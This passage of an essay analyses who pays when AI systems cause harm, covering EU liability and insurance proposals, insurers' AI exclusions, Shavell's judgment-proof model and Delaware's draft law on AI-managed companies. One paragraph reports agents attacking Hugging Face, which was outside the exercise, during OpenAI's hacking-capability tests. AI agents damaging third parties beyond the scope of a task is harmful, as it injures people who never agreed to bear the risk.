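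The draft regulation also capped the liability of an operator of a high-risk system at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. Victims of the same operation of a system would share these amounts. If four people each suffered €1 million of injuries, each would receive €500,000. They could still sue the producer if the system was defective, because Parliament wanted to keep product liability separate. The cap on death and injury claims went further than the cautious reading of the 2017 resolution, which limited only property claims.

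Parliament no longer proposed a permanent fund, and it opposed using EU public money to fill gaps in insurance. The draft's preamble encouraged member states to create special funds for exceptional cases, such as accidents with losses far above the cap. Another such case was harm by systems that the Commission had not yet classified as high-risk and that might therefore be uninsured. The people in the example would have depended on their government to set up such a fund after the accident.

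The Commission did not include the insurance duty or the cap in its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022. The proposal also contained no fund, and provided only for a later review of whether insurance was needed. It dealt mainly with evidence, and would have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so that July, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank.

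The EU did pass a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. The old directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items at no less than €70 million. The new one removes that option and bars contracts and national laws from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person under its rules.

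The new directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If nobody is liable, or the liable company is insolvent, it lets member states use a national compensation scheme, preferably one without public money, but does not require them to. Only human beings can claim under the directive, so a company harmed by an AI agent needs another basis for its claim. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the old directive largely ineffective.

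EU legislation therefore contains no insurance duty, compulsory fund or liability cap specifically for AI. A driverless car still needs motor insurance because it is a vehicle, but the owner of a software agent has no equivalent duty to insure against the agent emptying a stranger's bank account.

### Whether insurers will cover AI

Jeanmart's complaint about missing data has become more pressing since 2017. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported in April 2026 that US state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might void the cover.

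An insurer with approval for the exclusion may not have used it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. Many existing policies also still cover AI because they don't mention it. According to CSIS, injuries and physical property damage from AI defects are among the few AI risks that ordinary liability policies still generally cover. That coverage could end when the policies come up for renewal.

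Insurers are cautious partly because thousands of companies may run the same AI model, and one defect could hurt them all at once. By contrast, insurers can pay for one burned warehouse because most warehouses don't burn in the same year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". The size of a typical claim is also hard to predict. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

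Insurers also know too little about what their customers do with AI. An underwriter often can't see which models a company runs or whether its safeguards exist, and the companies with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy cover. Agents make this worse because, as the actuary James Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, they leave little record of their actions and may behave differently when given the same task twice. Even after a loss, it can be difficult to establish what an agent did, and predicting the next loss is harder still.

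Some specialist insurers are nevertheless selling policies. CSIS reports that Armilla AI offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Armilla's policies cover errors such as false statements by a model. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered cover that pays when a system's measured performance falls below an agreed target. This protects businesses that rely on the system but does not guarantee compensation for anyone the system injures. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, which is small compared with the lawsuits it faces.

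These limits suggest that a compulsory scheme is feasible for some kinds of AI. They exceed both the €6.45 million minimum for a road accident and the €2 million cap that Parliament proposed in 2020. But each limit applies per customer, so a company with 10,000 robots might have to spread $25 million over all their accidents. If no insurer will sell a policy, a duty to insure amounts to a ban on operating the AI, unless the state lets operators put up their own money instead.

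The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, shows what can happen without such a scheme. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it was an involuntary creditor. It asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account of the attack. Compulsory insurance could have given Hugging Face an insurer to claim against, though perhaps not for the sum it wanted.

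CSIS propose a government backstop for disasters that would exceed any private policy, and cite the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. The original 1957 act promised public money above the amount private insurers would cover and capped what operators owed. CSIS acknowledge that AI is a harder case. A nuclear accident happens at one of about a hundred known reactors, whereas a defect in a widely used model could cause losses in thousands of businesses with no common regulator. A backstop would also put taxpayers' money behind AI companies, which Parliament declined to do at EU level in 2020.

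## Minimum capital and limited liability for companies run by AI

If no insurer will cover an AI system and taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for the harm it does, a legislature can require the business that runs it to hold a minimum amount of assets, called minimum capital, before it may operate. Delaware's draft law on companies managed by AI agents combines such a requirement with limited liability. The owner sets money aside and in return is supposed to risk little more than that amount.

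AI agents already run small businesses. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a store an agent could manage. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the agent, called Luna, chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the staff. Suppose a company with limited liability owns such a shop and a badly stacked shelf falls on a customer. The customer can collect only what the company has and what its insurance pays, unless somebody else is also liable.

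### Why owners with little to lose take less care

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the American economist Steven Shavell studied people who could not pay in full for the harm they might do. He showed that they tend to take too little care and to take up dangerous activities too readily, because somebody else bears part of any loss.

Suppose an accident that does harm h happens with probability p in a given year, and the owner can lose at most A. The expected harm is p × h, but the owner's expected cost is only p × min(h, A), where min(h, A) is the smaller of h and A.

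Suppose an AI-run delivery company has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. For $30,000 a year, the owner could pay people to check the AI's riskier decisions, which would cut the chance to 1 percent. The checks would reduce the expected harm by $80,000 a year, from $100,000 to $20,000. Whether the owner pays for them depends on how much of that $80,000 the owner would save. In the table, the company is liable regardless of fault.

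| What is at stake for the owner | Owner's yearly saving from the checks | Worth $30,000? | Share of the loss the victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full loss, which the owner can afford | $80,000 | Yes | 100% |
| A fund of $250,000 | $10,000 | No | 12.5% |
| A fund of $750,000 | $30,000 | Break-even | 37.5% |
| The premium for $1 million of insurance, lower for owners who pay for checks | $40,000 | Yes | 50% |
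| The premium for $1 million of insurance, the same for everyone | $0 | No | 50% |

An owner who is fully liable and solvent would pay for the checks without any fund, and a fund would only get the money to the victim sooner. For other owners, encouraging care takes a smaller fund than compensating the victim. A fund slightly above $750,000 would make the checks worthwhile but leave the victim almost $1.25 million short.

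Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe that care, which is often difficult with AI. Owners with limited liability have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. The checks and a fair premium for the $1 million policy would together cost $40,000 a year, while an owner with a $250,000 fund who pays for neither expects to lose only $12,500.

Shavell's point about dangerous activities applies here too. Suppose the delivery company earns $40,000 a year before accidents. Even with the checks, their cost plus the remaining expected harm comes to $50,000 a year, so it would be better if nobody ran the company. But the owner with the $250,000 fund can skip the checks and still expect to make $27,500 a year.

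### What Delaware's draft requires

The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dates from June. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced it by 19 November. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, reported that it was likely to be introduced in 2027. To pass, it would need three-fifths of the votes in each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

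An Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, would be a legal person managed by an AI agent. The company, not the software, would own the assets and owe the debts. Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member, who supplies the capital. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. The trial would last 30 months, and each AIC would have 24 months to complete its test. A committee chaired by Delaware's Secretary of State would decide whom to admit.

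The member must fund the company at the start with cash or securities that are almost as good as cash. From then on, the AIC must hold at least the minimum capital in that form, and its total assets must exceed its debts by more than the minimum. It must also have "sufficient capital" for its line of business. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum, so the delivery company might need $250,000 or $2 million. The Secretary would not have to estimate what an accident would cost or set a higher minimum for riskier businesses, although the "sufficient capital" test might require those businesses to hold more.

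Unlike Pagallo's digital peculium, the draft has rules to stop owners from emptying the fund. Cash in an account that the AIC has pledged to a lender does not count toward the minimum. The AIC may not pay its member anything that would leave it short of capital, and a member who knowingly accepts such a payment must return the excess. Roman praetors had a similar rule for masters who stripped a peculium in bad faith. However, the AIC must reimburse its member for most of the costs of being sued as a member, and that money comes out of the assets available to victims.

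Insurance is optional, and because of insurers' exclusions for AI, even a member who wants cover might struggle to find it. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance, which protects the people who manage companies.

The official who sets the minimum would also have a reason to keep it low, because a high minimum would protect victims but put off applicants. Companies registered in Delaware pay more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue. Spotlight Delaware reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the current Secretary of State, said in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

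### What the member still owes

Under the draft, an AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone. If the delivery company has $250,000 and does $2 million of damage, the member would normally lose only the $250,000. The member is liable for more if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of the law. The member is also liable if it let the company do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" broadly to include people who should have known that the law prohibited what they were doing.

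Failing to provide enough capital has a less direct effect. If the AIC had too little capital when it did the harm, the victim may argue that the company was merely the member's instrument or agent, but must still persuade a court.

The member also remains liable for its own conduct. If it put the agent in charge of a fleet of vans without first testing the agent, a victim could sue the member for negligence, and the AIC's capital would not limit the damages. But the victim would have to prove negligence in court, and Karnow's Registry was meant to avoid that kind of lawsuit.

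Another clause could undo the limit. The member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the company's creditors can enforce this duty. After the accident, the delivery company has about $250,000 and owes $2 million, so it would need more than $2.25 million in assets to meet the requirements again. Read literally, the clause makes the member add about $2 million, which is enough to pay the victim in full.

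A member would reply that another part of the draft protects members from having to pay the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so the duty to add capital covers the ordinary running of the business and not the cost of a disaster. This is probably closer to what the drafters intended. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to join the sandbox. But the text does not settle the matter, and the victim's share could be 12.5 percent or 100 percent depending on which reading a court adopts.

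Even on the reading that favors victims, the duty protects them only as far as the member can pay. Applicants to the sandbox must be Delaware entities, not individuals, so the member could be a company with limited liability. The member must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to keep that capital. An AI developer could set up a small subsidiary to be the member, and a victim would then have to get past two companies to reach the developer's money.

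### Customers and bystanders

The draft protects people who deal with an AIC more than it protects bystanders. Before doing business with someone, an AIC must identify its member and explain that the law limits liability and that Delaware does not endorse the product. It must also say when the test will end and where to complain. It need not disclose how much capital it has unless the committee requires it. The company's public certificate of formation may not include the figure, and documents submitted to the regulators are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The European Parliament's proposed register, by contrast, would have let anyone look up the limits of a robot's fund.

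The draft lets AICs test their products only with counterparties, which it defines as entities, not individuals. Read literally, this would let a shop like Andon Market sell to companies but not to ordinary shoppers. That may be a drafting mistake, since the draft also says consumer protection law applies.

These disclosures do not help a pedestrian hit by a delivery van. Applicants must describe the risks to outsiders, but the committee only has to satisfy itself that counterparties are protected if the test fails. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded the point with "fair enough" but doubted any company would do it. The committee could refuse such an application. It could also require far more capital or insurance before approving it, but the draft does not oblige it to.

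Once an AIC has dissolved and paid its known debts, the member can take whatever is left. People who discover their injuries later can recover from the member only up to the amount it took. If the AIC published a notice of its dissolution, they have three years from the date of publication to sue.

### The dispute over the shield

Patibanda-Sanchez defended the plan in Fortune with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that AI agents will do business whatever legislators decide. They expect this business to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach if American states offer no suitable legal form. An AIC would give victims a log of what the agent did and a named defendant with money, and officials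 could shut the AIC down.

This argument is strong if the alternative to an AIC is an anonymous agent, but often the alternative is an ordinary company. Nay himself argued in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without human help. Delaware's limited liability companies, a common form for small businesses, need no minimum capital, so in that respect victims would be better off with an AIC. But the draft also gives members a protection that owners of ordinary companies lack. As long as the AIC has adequate capital, its victims can't hold a member liable merely by showing that the company was the member's instrument.

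Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The usual justification for limited liability fits the AIC badly. People who buy a few shares in a large company can't supervise its managers, and few would invest if they could lose their homes. An AIC has one owner, who chooses the agent, can retrain it and receives the profits.

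On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot reports that Comer fears it could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. He also wants to know about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The inquiry may not continue after Comer's time as chair. Sprunt (2026) reports in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* that Robert Garcia, a Democrat, is due to take over the committee.

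Comer's warning applies only partly to AI developers. The draft shields members and does not mention the companies that train the models. A developer would get the protection by becoming a member, but would still be liable for its own negligence.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had raised a similar concern in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), that people could use artificial persons to escape liability. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which governments set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and British courts held that its creditors could not collect from the member states because the council was a separate legal person. An AIC would have capital and an identifiable owner, which answers some of the objection. But the council's creditors could not collect even though its members were identifiable and far richer than most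 companies.

In 2022 Idaho passed a law denying AI legal personhood, and Utah did the same in 2024. Such laws do not obviously rule out something like an AIC, where the legal person is a company and the AI only manages it. They also do not stop the owner of an ordinary company from leaving its decisions to an AI agent. The owner then keeps limited liability, and anyone harmed has no minimum capital to claim against.

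### Reaching the people behind the company

Defenders of limited liability can reply that courts may pierce the corporate veil and make the owners pay. Courts do this rarely and unpredictably, and Delaware's are especially reluctant. Judges consider, for example, whether the owners mixed the company's money with their own, left the company with too little capital or used it to deceive people.

In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued the man behind the taxi business. He had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable merely because each company had so little. If the required insurance was inadequate, the court said, the legislature should raise it.

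A legal minimum can therefore hurt victims when it is too low, because judges may treat a company that meets it as sufficiently funded. Delaware's draft goes further by making adequate capital a defense against some of the arguments for piercing the veil. It also sets no limit on how many AICs one member may own, so a member could split a fleet among several of them, as the taxi owner did with his companies.

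Courts would have to pierce the veil fairly often to change an owner's behavior. In the delivery example, the owner with a $250,000 fund would find the checks worthwhile only if courts made the owner pay the remaining $1.75 million after at least 29 percent of accidents. If courts did so after 10 percent of accidents, the checks would save the owner $17,000 a year, still much less than they cost.

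Victims could also sue the model's developer, which may have far more money than the AIC. The draft leaves such claims to ordinary law, so the victim would again have to prove fault or a defect. The AIC's agent must document everything it does, which would help to establish what happened but may not explain why the agent did it. The developer could also blame the member's instructions.

Liability gives developers a reason to make their models safer, but the member decides whether a particular delivery company pays people to check its agent. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders have unlimited liability for injuries to outsiders and keep limited liability for contracts. Delaware could adopt the same division for AICs. Counterparties who had received the disclosures could claim only against the company, while an injured pedestrian could claim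 the full amount from the member.

Such a rule would work only if the member could pay. Delaware would also have to require insurance, a guarantee from the member's parent company or a bond like the one Werbach proposes. Otherwise an owner could avoid the rule by naming a company with no assets as the member.
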